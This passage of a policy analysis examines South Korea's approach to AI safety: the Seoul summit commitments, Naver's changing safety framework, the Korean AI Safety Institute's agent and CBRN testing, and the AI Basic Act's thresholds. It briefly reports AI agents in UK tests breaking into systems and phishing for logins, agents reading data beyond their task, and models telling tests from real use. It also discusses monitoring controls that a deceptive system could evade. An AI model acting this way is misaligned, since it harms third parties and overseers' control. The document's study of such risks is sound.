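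Brazil, China and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign the Ministerial Statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. China's missing signature mattered most, but it was not a complete withdrawal from these talks. Chinese representatives joined the ministers' discussions in Seoul, and a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed the commitments there. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that China later signed the declaration at the French summit.

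### How innovation and inclusion joined safety

South Korea openly sought a broader summit than Britain's. The day before it began, Park Sang-wook, the president's senior adviser on science and technology, told reporters that the British meeting had focused on safety and that Seoul would present the principles of safety, innovation and inclusion. The presidential office later described this broader agenda as one of the summit's main achievements.

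The two host governments stressed different things even in a joint announcement of the results. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* puts biological weapons and evasion of oversight near the top. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said that companies would set risk thresholds beyond which they would not release their models, and that governments would work out where risks become severe. Lee Jong-ho, the Korean science minister, began with the three goals, then promised cooperation between safety institutes and talked about low-power AI chips, which could reduce AI's environmental impact. He did not mention thresholds, biological weapons or evasion of oversight.

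The Bletchley governments had already recommended "pro-innovation" rules and an inclusive approach as supporting principles. South Korea helped to make innovation and inclusion goals equal to safety, and the leaders at the Seoul summit accepted this, calling the three "interrelated goals".

There was a reasonable case for the change. Kenya, Rwanda and Indonesia signed the Ministerial Statement, and none of them builds frontier models. Their governments had more reason to attend if the summit also dealt with education, access to computing and how widely AI's benefits are shared. South Korea also had a commercial interest, since the ministers encouraged low-power chips and Korean companies make chips.

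Even with innovation and inclusivity added to the agenda, safety got the most space in the Ministerial Statement. It has six paragraphs, compared with four on innovation and three on inclusivity, and they are the most detailed. The additions probably had a larger effect on how officials could describe the summit afterwards. With three equal goals, a government could present almost any AI policy as a continuation of what it had agreed in Seoul.

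### President Yoon's speech and the Korean press

President Yoon Suk-yeol announced publicly for the first time in his opening remarks that South Korea would set up an AI safety institute. He said the country must secure AI safety to limit the technology's harmful effects and protect society's well-being and democracy. He also wanted everyone to enjoy AI's benefits, regardless of income or location. The passages Asia Economy quoted do not mention mass death or machines escaping control.

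Officials explained the plan partly in terms of industrial policy. One told the newspaper that safety was a key part of the AI Semiconductor Initiative, a set of nine projects unveiled in April 2024 to make South Korea one of the top three AI countries. The official described the institute as a way of "securing safety technology". The presidential office also said hosting the summit reflected South Korea's determination to secure global leadership. Asia Economy opened its article by describing the institute as a way both to gain an advantage in the AI race and to reduce harm.

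These purposes are compatible up to a point, since better tests and safeguards help companies sell their products. The Korea Times (2024) reported that Prime Minister Han Duck-soo told a forum during the summit that safety is crucial to "sustainability in the global market". But a government that values safety because it helps Korean companies compete has little reason to accept a safety measure that would slow them down.

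On the summit's opening day, Asia Economy's *"AI Safety Discussions Grow Increasingly Heated"…Focus on Weapons, Crime, and Inequality* reported Geoffrey Hinton's view that AI could pose an extinction-level threat. He thought AI might learn to think independently within a few years and try to dominate society. The article began with an argument from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, that car makers had a century to develop safety standards but AI developers would have far less time.

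Even so, the article gives readers little help in deciding whether Hinton is right, because it quotes no Korean scientist and no one who disagrees with him. It also summarises the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which researchers prepared for the summit, but the article's English version misnames the report's subject as "Artificial General Intelligence". That term usually means a future system that can match people at almost any task, whereas the report was about general-purpose AI, including systems already in use. The mistake probably arose because both Korean terms contain the word 범용 (*beomyong*).

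The Korea Times article covered a different promise, the Seoul AI Business Pledge, and emphasised diversity, inclusion and equal benefits. Someone who read only that article might have thought the companies came to Seoul mainly to discuss fairness.

None of these articles quotes a Korean civic group, so they do not show whether such groups objected to the guest list or thought the governments had overlooked important harms. The Seoul texts have obvious gaps. Hinton complained that governments had shown no willingness to regulate military AI, and the texts contain nothing about it. The ministers' paragraph on weapons covers non-state actors but not armies. The scientific report warned of disruption to the labour market, but the ministers offered workers little beyond retraining.

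Civic groups also had a small formal role. The leaders and ministers promised to work with "civil society", while the companies agreed only to explain how, "if at all", they involve outside groups in assessing risks.

### How the Seoul commitments work

The companies' text has the clearest instructions of the four. A copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI policy documents, contains eight numbered promises. The first four form a procedure:

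1. The company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless it took precautions. It explains how it chose them and gives examples.
2. It assesses its models against the thresholds before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also monitors how close a model is to crossing one.
3. It decides how to keep the risk below the threshold, for instance by changing the model's behaviour or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from thieves.
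4. It continues only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no precaution is good enough, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

Suppose a company decides that no model may give an untrained person enough help to produce a dangerous virus, and its testers find that a new model gives that much help. The company trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter and asks outside experts to try to get past both. If the experts fail, the company can release the model. Otherwise, unless it has a better safeguard, it has to keep the model off the market and may have to stop developing it.

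The companies also promised to keep improving their methods, assign staff and money to the work, and tell the public how they were carrying it out. They could withhold commercially sensitive details from the public but were supposed to share them with trusted bodies such as their home government. Each company had to publish a safety framework before the summit in France, a little under nine months later.

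*From Turing to Tomorrow* traces the approach to frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. The Seoul commitments were therefore close to those companies' existing policies, but the two Korean signatories had to write new ones.

Each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own models, which is an obvious weakness. Governments and outside evaluators contribute only where the company considers it appropriate, and companies face no penalty for breaking a promise. A company can also change its approach if it publishes its reasons.

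The definition of frontier AI is also a problem for South Korea, because the commitments apply only to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company whose models are somewhat behind the best American systems could sign and then argue, with some justification, that the commitments do not cover any of its models. Its signature would still have some value, since its models might improve, but the company could postpone most of the obligations indefinitely.

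### The Korean signatories

Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The others were Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu AI from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) counts twenty signatories in all, eight of which had not published a framework.

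The Seoul AI Business Pledge, which Lee Jong-ho announced with fourteen companies on 22 May, was separate from these commitments. Six of the companies were Korean: Samsung Electronics, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, KT, Naver and Kakao. LG, SK Telecom, KT and Kakao made only this pledge in Seoul. According to Asia Economy's *"Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'*, the companies that signed agreed to work more closely with AI safety institutes and to take measures to identify AI-generated content. These promises are useful but much less demanding than a commitment not to develop a dangerous model.

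### Naver's framework of 2024

Naver published its AI Safety Framework on 17 June 2024, four weeks after the summit and nearly eight months before the deadline. Asia Economy's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework* described it as the first attempt of its kind in South Korea.

Naver (2024) divided the dangers of AI into loss of control and misuse. It defined loss of control as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", which would be an existential risk if permanent. Naver said it took this risk seriously and would watch for warning signs. Its example of misuse was the development of biochemical weapons. Naver is one of South Korea's largest internet companies, and its official document discussed the gravest AI risks in stronger language than the ministers had used.

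To monitor loss of control, Naver sorted AI systems into three levels:

| Level | Meaning | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale AI | Very large AI systems | No regular cycle |
| Frontier AI | The most capable systems that exist or will arrive in the next few years | Every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold |
| Future AI | Systems that do not exist yet | To be decided once their abilities are clearer |

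Naver wanted to catch sudden improvements between regular evaluations. It suggested measuring capability by the amount of computing used in training, because larger systems usually perform better. If Naver evaluated a model in January and finished a successor in February with six times as much computing, it would evaluate the successor immediately instead of waiting until April. Computing is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to capability. A model trained with six times as much computing is not necessarily six times as capable, and a better training method might greatly improve a model with no extra computing.

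The schedule is fairly precise, but Naver did not describe what the evaluators would test, which results would be alarming or how it would respond. The Seoul commitments require thresholds with examples, and Naver's framework has none for loss of control, so a company could follow the schedule exactly, find something worrying and still have no rule requiring it to stop.

Naver came closer to the commitments on misuse. It classified each system by its purpose and its need for safeguards:

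| Purpose | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until further safeguards are in place |
| Special | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

The bottom-right cell is equivalent to the strongest Seoul commitment, but Naver thought such cases might arise "in theory" and promised only not to deploy the system, without promising to stop developing it. The decision would pass from the Future AI Center, a group of specialists, to a risk management group and finally to the board.

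Most of the practical work Naver described addressed other problems. It had built datasets about Korean culture and society and used them to make its HyperCLOVA X models safer. In April 2024 it had invited people to provoke AI models into seven kinds of failure, including human rights violations, disinformation, bias and help with cyberattacks. The seven did not include biological weapons or escape from human control. A Korean company has good reasons to test for Korean prejudices that American developers might miss, but such tests do not measure the risk of losing control of AI.

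Naver's own account of that risk also became milder. An August 2024 article from Naver's AI brand, CLOVA (2024), said humans could lose control if they gave an AI too much power or left decisions to it entirely. Its examples of misuse were disinformation and scams. These problems are real but less extreme than human disempowerment and biochemical weapons.

### How outside groups judged the frameworks

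The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, checked the original sixteen companies when the deadline arrived. Most had not kept all their promises, according to *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy. The release singles out Mistral AI, Meta and xAI.

The French non-profit SaferAI made a more detailed assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks, including Naver's, on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest-scoring framework on each criterion would have scored 54%.

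Naver received no credit for having a senior executive in charge of risk, and scored 0% on risk culture and on encouraging staff to speak up. Only four of the twelve companies received any credit for having such an executive. Naver's missing threshold was also a common failing. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and Stelling and colleagues also found that plans for loss of control were badly underdeveloped across the industry, often amounting to a list of research questions.

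The scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues assessed what the companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do, and some of the scoring was subjective. The nuclear industry has also had decades of accidents and regulation to learn from. Still, they checked for things that matter if the public is to hold companies to their word, and most frameworks left the companies free to decide almost everything later.

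### Samsung's framework

Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or other product rather than in a data centre. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, mentioned it in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* but did not include it among the frontier frameworks. The March 2025 version lists seven signatories with no framework, then discusses IBM and Samsung separately. That makes nine companies without a recognised frontier framework, so Samsung is probably among the eight that Zhang and colleagues later counted.

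Samsung chose to sign commitments about frontier models, though it could reasonably argue that it mainly puts AI into devices and does not train models at the frontier. A model small enough to fit in a phone's limited memory is less likely to help with a biological weapon than the largest systems. If Samsung believed that none of its models qualified as frontier models, it could still have published a short framework explaining this and describing what it would do if that changed.

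### Naver's revision of 2026

Naver announced ASF 2.0, a new version of its AI Safety Framework, at the AI Safety Seoul Forum on 8 July 2026. Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, said the problem had grown from making one model safe to running services that combine several models and serve tens of millions of people (Lee, 2026, *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, Edaily). Naver had put AI into its search and shopping services, some of which use models from other companies. The AI Basic Act had also taken effect that January.

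Naver (2026) now classifies risks by who might suffer (users, other members of society or the "AI service ecosystem") and what they might lose (life and physical safety, economic value or freedom from unjust discrimination). None of the nine resulting categories is loss of control, and the term does not appear in the document. Naver says it built the new categories on the *misuse* risks of the 2024 framework, but does not explain what happened to the other half of that framework, which covered loss of control.

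The new document also has no three-month evaluation cycle and no sixfold trigger. Naver decides on precautions with a new table:

| Type of service | High impact on people | Low impact on people |
|---|---|---|
| Special domain (high-impact AI under the AI Basic Act) | Assess the impact before launch and keep evaluating afterwards | Prepare suitable safeguards in advance |
| General domain | Prepare suitable safeguards in advance, particularly for services with a broad range of uses | For narrow uses, set basic safeguards, then respond to problems after launch |

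In 2024 the most dangerous cell meant "do not deploy", but now it means a more thorough assessment. Naver says it checks whether a service meets its safety standards, so it may well refuse to launch one that fails, but it no longer has a written rule requiring this.

The revision improves other parts of the framework. Naver set up a dedicated AI Safety Center in March 2026 and gave it some independence from the teams that run the services, though the board still has the final say. This partly fills the governance gaps that Stelling and colleagues had identified. Safety checks of whole services also make sense, because a harmless model can become dangerous when an engineer connects it to payments or personal data.

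Naver may not have abandoned the earlier evaluations. The current copy of the 2024 framework names the AI Safety Center as its manager, so Naver has reissued it since the Center opened, and the 2026 document does not say that the old schedule has ended. Naver could also argue that its models are not among the world's most advanced, although in August 2024 it called its own model a frontier model. The Seoul signatories promised to publish their reasons for any change of approach, and Naver has explained why it added services but not why loss of control is missing.

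Korean journalists did not press the company on this. Lee's article, 아시아투데이's *네이버, AI 안전성 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개…서비스 중심 관리*, and 박's Herald Business report, *네이버, AI탭 안전성까지 챙긴다…'ASF 2.0' 공개*, all presented the revision as an expansion from model performance and risks to service safety. This was the company's own account, and it is accurate but incomplete. None of the three articles mentioned that Naver had once promised to watch for human disempowerment.

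Naver followed the framework with a progress report in September 2026, summarised in the Newspim reporter 정's article *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개*. The company had divided the risks of its services into 110 items and built a toolkit that scores an AI's answers on both harmfulness and usefulness, so that a model does not score well simply by refusing every question. It planned to expand its cooperation with KAIST, Seoul National University, Korea University and the Korean AISI.

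## Which risks do the AI Safety Institute and the AI Basic Act address?

Both the Korean AISI and the AI Basic Act formally cover catastrophic risk. The institute's founding remit includes loss of control, and the Act sets safety duties for the largest AI models. But the institute's best documented tests are about AI agents leaking private data, and Korean models are probably far too small for the Act's safety duties to apply. While the government was working out how to apply the Act, companies complained mainly about labelling, paperwork and the definition of "high-impact" AI.

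### A research institute without regulatory powers

The institute grew out of President Yoon's promise at the Seoul summit. The science ministry opened it in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, to address risks from AI's technical limitations, misuse and loss of control, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. The same day, 24 companies, universities and research bodies joined a consortium to work with it.

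The institute recruits through the website of its parent body, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), according to Korea AISI's *AISI Career*. The AI Safety Institute's head, Kim Myung-joo (also spelled Myuhng-Ju Kim), was previously a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University. At the opening, he said the institute was not a regulator and would not hold back Korean AI companies' expansion abroad. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* also reported that the institute was short of staff for international work and described its position under ETRI as a limitation.

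The institute's legal basis is Article 12 of the AI Basic Act, which Kim reproduced in Korea AISI's slides from 2025. The article allows the science minister to run a safety institute but does not oblige him to. It defines AI safety as a state in which people's lives, bodies and property have protection from AI risks and society has grounds for trusting AI. This is broad enough to include a catastrophe, and also a faulty chatbot that costs someone money. The institute has six tasks:

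1. defining and analysing risks;
2. studying safety policy;
3. researching evaluation standards and methods;
4. researching safety technology and technical standards;
5. working with foreign partners;
6. supporting the safety of the very large models that Article 32 covers.

None of these tasks gives the institute the power to inspect a company, demand a model or stop a release. Kim, the institute's director, confirmed this in a November 2026 interview with Kim Dong-won of ZDNet Korea, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026). The director said the institute supplies evidence about risks, and companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict its functions.

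The Korean institute has at least about 30 researchers, since that many attended a workshop in January 2026, according to Korea AISI's *인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026). Its budget is unclear. The British institute, which changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute in February 2025, had more than 100 technical staff that year and an annual budget of about £66 million. It belongs to the government's technology department and, like the Korean institute, has no legal power to block a release. The Korean institute has a firmer legal basis, because an act of parliament provides for it.

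The British institute's main advantage, apart from money, is access to the leading models. In August 2026 it reported on 122 safety tests of models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. In 10 cases, agents had gone beyond the limits of the test on the real internet, according to Asia Business Daily's *UK AI Safety Institute*. Some broke into other organisations' software or emailed people to try to steal their login details. These cases are direct evidence about a form of loss of control.

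Kim would like to test such models before their release. He told Kim Dong-won that the institute still had to secure access, since companies do not let evaluators in just because they want to test something. He thought South Korea would need diplomacy and new rules as well as better testing skills. Without access, the institute can test a foreign model only after its release, when Koreans may already be using it.

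The institute has a cooperation agreement with OpenAI to share knowledge about evaluation methods and benchmarks for high-risk fields, according to Digital Today. The science ministry has a separate agreement with Anthropic to study AI's effects on cyberattack and defence, assess Korean-language misuse and test autonomous agents by attacking them, according to Digital Today's *Science ministry, Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security*. These agreements may lead to earlier access to models, but sharing methods does not give a right to examine an unreleased model.

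### The tests with Singapore

The institute's best documented test is a joint project with Singapore's AI Safety Institute. It examined whether AI agents could finish ordinary office work without exposing sensitive data when nobody was attacking them or trying to trick them. The two institutes published a first account in January 2026, Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), and a fuller report in June.

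They used 12 tasks, such as setting up a new employee and finding something on a website. Singapore AISI (2026) explains that the tasks covered five kinds of failure:

- **Data awareness:** the agent does not recognise that something, such as a password, is sensitive.
- **Audience awareness:** it gives outsiders information meant for colleagues.
- **Policy compliance:** it breaks the organisation's rules on handling data.
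- **Data minimisation:** it collects or uses more information than the task needs.
- **Access boundaries:** it goes into files or systems that it should leave alone.

Each institute ran the same scenarios in its own test environment, and a language model graded the results against criteria written for each task. None of the three agents they tested was fully correct and fully safe in every scenario. Agents often completed a task but opened information they did not need. Singapore AISI concludes that a correct result is not enough to show that an agent is safe.

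Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to create accounts for a new employee. The agent creates them all correctly, but also reads the employee's medical record while doing so. A tester who checks only the finished accounts will give the agent full marks and miss the problem, which is visible in the log of its actions. More serious failures can be missed in the same way, such as an agent switching off a safeguard before completing its task.

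The results therefore have some bearing on loss of control, because agents exceeded what their task required without anyone asking them to. But reading an unnecessary file is much less extreme than resisting shutdown or self-copying to another computer, and the two institutes did not test whether agents would do either. The grading is another limitation, since the institutes acknowledge that human and automated graders may disagree about a task and its context. With only 12 tasks, a few disputed grades could change the overall results.

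South Korea also took part in a larger exercise, the third of its kind according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Eight countries and the European Commission compared ways of testing agents. Singapore led the work on data leaks and fraud, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The participants were mainly interested in problems with testing methods, so their results are not a good guide to which models are dangerous.

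### Agents on a social network

Another experiment by the Korean institute is more relevant to loss of control. The institute built a social network for AI agents and carried out attack experiments on five Korean and foreign models. The agents did not act as a group, but the institute found attempts to extract sensitive information. The only published account seems to be a few lines in a Newspim column by Ha Min-hoe, a management consultant who writes about AI.

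Group behaviour matters because several agents might do together what none could do alone, such as dividing up an attack or warning one another about a monitor. The experiment found no such behaviour, which is mildly reassuring. But Ha does not name the models or say how many agents took part, how long they ran or whether they had any reason to cooperate. If each agent could reach its goal alone, the result would be weak evidence of how agents behave when cooperation helps them. The finding about sensitive information is easier to accept, since one clear attempt is enough to show that such attempts happen.

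### Weapons of mass destruction

The institute's work on mass-casualty misuse is less well known. From 26 to 29 January 2026 it hosted an exchange on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The US State Department organised the event and sent 11 people from the department, two national laboratories and the American AI standards centre. Participants discussed how AI could help weapons spread, with particular attention to biology.

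Korea AISI presented its research on agents in sealed test environments, on software that writes test questions about CBRN, and on "uplift", the extra ability an AI model gives a person. Uplift matters most here because a model that guides an untrained person past the difficult steps could add much more danger than one that repeats what is in any library. The participants also visited the Agency for Defense Development, South Korea's military research body.

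This event, held four days after the AI Basic Act took effect, was a serious discussion of catastrophic risk by the institution best placed to have it. It was for specialists, and the institute's public notice about it has drawn only a few hundred views. The notice contains no test results, so outsiders cannot learn from it whether any Korean model gives dangerous help. There is good reason to keep detailed results secret, since they could help an attacker.

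The institute also works on the risk of cyberattacks by AI. Its slides include an international project that used "capture the flag" problems, in which a system has to find hidden text by exploiting a security flaw. Kim said in November that such separate puzzles were no longer enough, and that evaluators should watch an AI find a weakness, enter a system and reach its target. Kim said they need more computing power and money for this because the runs are long and they have to repeat each one.

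The institute has also evaluated the models in the government's programme to build Korean foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other products can use. It took part in assessments for Kakao and the National Assembly before they put AI into use. The slides describe both public and confidential results, so the institute may well have tested for dangers it has not written about.

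In July 2026 the Korean and Canadian institutes signed a memorandum to exchange information about AI risks and methods, according to Canada NewsWire's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). Ha adds that they will cooperate on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. This could improve Korean evaluations.

### The dangers Kim stresses in public

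Kim talks to general audiences mostly about harm that AI is already causing people or could soon cause. He lectured at AI World 2026 in Seoul on 9 September, three days before Amodei called for slower development. The Financial News's report on the lecture opens with his account of a mass shooting in Canada. He said the killers had asked ChatGPT how many people they would have to kill to make the news in all 50 states, and that it had answered. The reference to 50 states suggests an American case, so Kim or the newspaper may have combined two incidents.

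Kim blamed the chatbot's tendency to flatter and satisfy its user, which in this case put other people in danger. He also discussed unfair automated marking of exams and what he called "AI psychosis", in which some users come to believe that the AI's abilities are their own. Others treat it as an all-knowing god, or become so attached to it that they cannot make decisions without it. The newspaper's summary also describes the collapse of trust, when people can no longer tell real from fake, as a national risk.

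One example in the lecture did concern a possible weapon of mass destruction. Kim cited an American paper in which AI produced 40,000 toxic substances in six hours. This is almost certainly a 2022 experiment in which researchers at a drug company made a program search for harmful molecules instead of avoiding them. The program, a specialised scientific tool rather than a chatbot, only designed the molecules on a computer. Nobody made them, and producing a weapon would still have required materials, equipment and skill. The example is a fair warning about misuse, but "produced" makes the danger sound more immediate than it was.

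The extinction argument had been in the headlines for two months by the November interview. Kim said that the AI dangers visible so far were only the beginning, but his examples were everyday ones. The national university entrance exam was that day, and he worried that candidates could use AI glasses to cheat and take places from honest ones. He also said that an AI agent acting for one person might delete files or spend money in a way that harms someone else, so even people who never use AI could be victims.

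His remedies would also be useful against larger failures:

- Engineers should decide in advance which information and actions an agent may use.
- A person should approve steps that are hard to reverse, such as deleting important files or making payments.
- A second AI should monitor the agent, because people cannot follow everything it does.
- Companies should keep logs, so that investigators can tell a bad instruction from a bad decision by the AI.

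Alignment researchers who worry about extinction recommend similar controls. The main difference is that Kim's proposals depend on the agent not deliberately getting around them. That assumption is reasonable for today's office software but less so for a system that can deceive its monitors. Kim Dong-won's article does not quote him on human extinction.

Kim also wants the public to report problems. The institute plans to open an online portal in early 2027, and 80 volunteers have already begun looking for errors and dangerous behaviour in AI products. Volunteers can find many faults, but only in AI that the public already uses.

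The institute does tell Korean readers about graver risks, mainly by translating other people's work. In March 2026, Korea AISI's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026) announced a Korean version of the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by a large group of international experts. Kim's slides show that the original report classes loss of control as a malfunction and help with CBRN weapons as misuse. The 2026 report, as Ha summarises it, found that current AI could not yet cause a loss of control, but that its ability to work independently was growing quickly. It also warned that some models could tell a test from real use.

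In May 2026 Kim announced that a Korean edition of the new report was in preparation. It would include 26 domestic cases on subjects such as technical safeguards, companies' risk management, misuse and hallucination, according to *'2026 International AI Safety Report' Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026), from the Korea Development Institute (KDI), a state think tank. Local cases should make the report more relevant to Korean readers. They may also shift its emphasis away from catastrophic risk and toward problems such as hallucination, which have already occurred in South Korea many times.

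The institute's researchers have their own, more neutral framework, a Korean "risk map". It divides causes into people acting normally, people acting maliciously, AI used as a tool and AI acting autonomously. It also records whether a problem arose in design, development, deployment or use, what it harmed, and which ministry should respond. The map could classify an uncontrolled AI as easily as a minor billing error, but it does not by itself show which deserves more attention.

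### What the AI Basic Act requires of very large models

The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* distinguishes three sets of obligations, one of which is safety requirements for frontier models. Korean lawyers usually call these models "high-performance AI" (고성능 AI). The safety requirements, in Article 32, are the part of the Act most relevant to catastrophic risk.

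Under Article 32, a company must identify, assess and reduce a model's risks throughout the model's life. It must also have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results of this work to the science minister. The article does not name the dangers to look for, so a company could examine biological weapons and loss of control in detail, or concentrate on milder problems.

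The enforcement decree, the regulation that fills in the Act's details, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) over the whole of a model's training. The duties apply only to models that pass this threshold and also meet the ministry's criteria on technical level and risk.

Training computation can be estimated with a standard rule of thumb:

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

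Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the pieces of text in its training data. LG's EXAONE 4.0, from July 2025, has 32 billion parameters and learned from about 14 trillion tokens:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (14 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁴

LG would have to use about 37 times as much computation to reach the threshold at which Article 32 could apply. Newer Korean models may be closer. According to Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026), the American research group Epoch AI put models from all four teams in the government's programme on its list of notable models in 2026, but a model can be on that list without being near the threshold.

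Grok 4, which Elon Musk's US company xAI released in July 2025, probably exceeds the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Epoch AI estimated that its training took about 5 × 10²⁶. The Act applies to foreign companies when their conduct abroad affects Korean users or the Korean market. But the estimate did not come from xAI, and the ministry would still have to find that Grok 4 met the other criteria. Korean officials said in January 2026 that they knew of no model, Korean or foreign, that met all of them.

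The European Union's threshold is lower, at 10²⁵ operations. By the same formula, training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Korean one.

The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. If a company breaks Article 32, the ministry must first investigate and order it to correct the problem, and can fine it only if it ignores the order. The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the Act's first year, which ends in January 2027. A fine of this size is trivial for a company that can afford to train a frontier model, though a public order from the ministry might damage its reputation.

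### Why "high-impact" AI is different

Most Korean discussion of risk under the Act is about high-impact AI (고영향 AI), which is a separate category. A system falls into this category because of what it does, regardless of the model's size.

| | Very large models | High-impact AI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | Training computation of at least 10²⁶ operations, plus the ministry's criteria | Use in a listed area where a mistake could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights |
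| Examples | Probably the largest American models | Hiring, lending, medical devices, drinking water, nuclear facilities |
| Main duties | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, send results to the ministry | Manage risks, explain decisions, protect users, provide human oversight |
| Article | 32 | 33–35 |

The listed areas include energy, drinking water, medicine and nuclear power, all of which worried Choi Byeong-ho in 2023, so lawmakers addressed an important part of his concern. A company that uses a small program to control a reactor has duties even though the program isn't capable of outwitting people.

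The category is less useful against risks from a general-purpose model that nobody has deployed in a listed area. For example, someone could ask an ordinary chatbot for help with a pathogen, or an office agent could break into another company's network. If the model is also below the computing threshold, neither set of duties clearly applies. The Act also exempts AI used solely for national defence or security.

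Ha also criticises the Act for limiting incident reporting to extremely large models, since most of the agents people use are smaller. Ha wants reporting to cover agents too, with a voluntary system for near misses modelled on aviation, where staff can report mistakes without fear of punishment. This would be an improvement, because the number of operations used to train a model doesn't indicate what tools and permissions an agent has.

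### How Koreans argued about the Act

The government presented the Act mainly as support for industry. When the National Assembly passed it in December 2024, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) highlighted three parts: new bodies to promote AI, help for research and data centres, and a basis for trust in high-impact and generative AI. It did not highlight the duties for very large models. In the Act's current contents list (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026), about fifteen articles deal with developing the technology and the industry, and one deals with the safety of very large models.

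In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, 양 (2025) describes the Act as combining Europe's emphasis on rights with America's emphasis on industry, with somewhat more weight on industry. He accepts that AI's side effects might be unprecedented, which is one reason for governments to control them in advance. His article is mainly about social security rather than catastrophe.

Most lobbying came in the autumn of 2025, when the ministry was drafting the decree. The draft was open for comment for 40 days, until 22 December, and its main clarifications concerned high-impact AI, transparency and impact assessments, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. American technology companies belonged to two groups that responded. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) objected most strongly to the transparency rules, the scope of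 high-impact AI and the impact assessments, and wanted the ministry to separate the duties of companies that build AI from those of companies that use it in their services. BSA, a software industry group, asked for more detailed guidance in its *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」시행령 (안)* (2025) so that companies could predict what compliance would involve.

These are sensible concerns about an ambiguous law, but none is about whether the Act would prevent a catastrophe. The computing threshold drew one direct criticism, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that usually favours light regulation. In *통합적 접근의 명암*, 김 and 오마르 (2025) argued that the threshold, the labelling rules and the high-impact category would produce paperwork without making companies properly accountable. They liked the Act's support for data, training and industrial clusters, but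 thought its regulations misjudged the risks.

The think tank's criticism of the paperwork is fair, because a company can submit a risk assessment without making its model any safer. But a threshold at least identifies the few companies that the ministry should question first, and companies can calculate before release whether a model meets it. The same criticism would also support stricter rules, with outside testing and larger fines, although the think tank did not want them.

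Later amendments did not make catastrophic risk more prominent. One that took full effect in July 2026 was mainly about public procurement and access to AI. The ministry proposed to widen the definition of people at a disadvantage in using AI to include jobseekers, farmers and women returning to work, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

Legislators discussed extinction and loss of control in the autumn of 2026 in response to questions from OhmyNews. Kim Hyun, a member of the ruling Democratic Party who works on AI legislation, told OhmyNews that the extinction debate did not apply to South Korea yet because the country was still building its own models. She divided misuse problems into AI that hacks on its own and people who use AI to do harm. She thought companies should solve the first and education would help with the second. Asked what parliament was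 doing, she pointed to an amendment that would link scattered training data in one national system, partly to make safety checks easier.

Her answer is consistent with Article 32, under which companies assess their own models. It is less convincing for South Korea, whose own companies are probably below the threshold. If the AI most likely to escape control is American or Chinese, Korean users depend on foreign companies to solve the problem, even with a better Korean data system.

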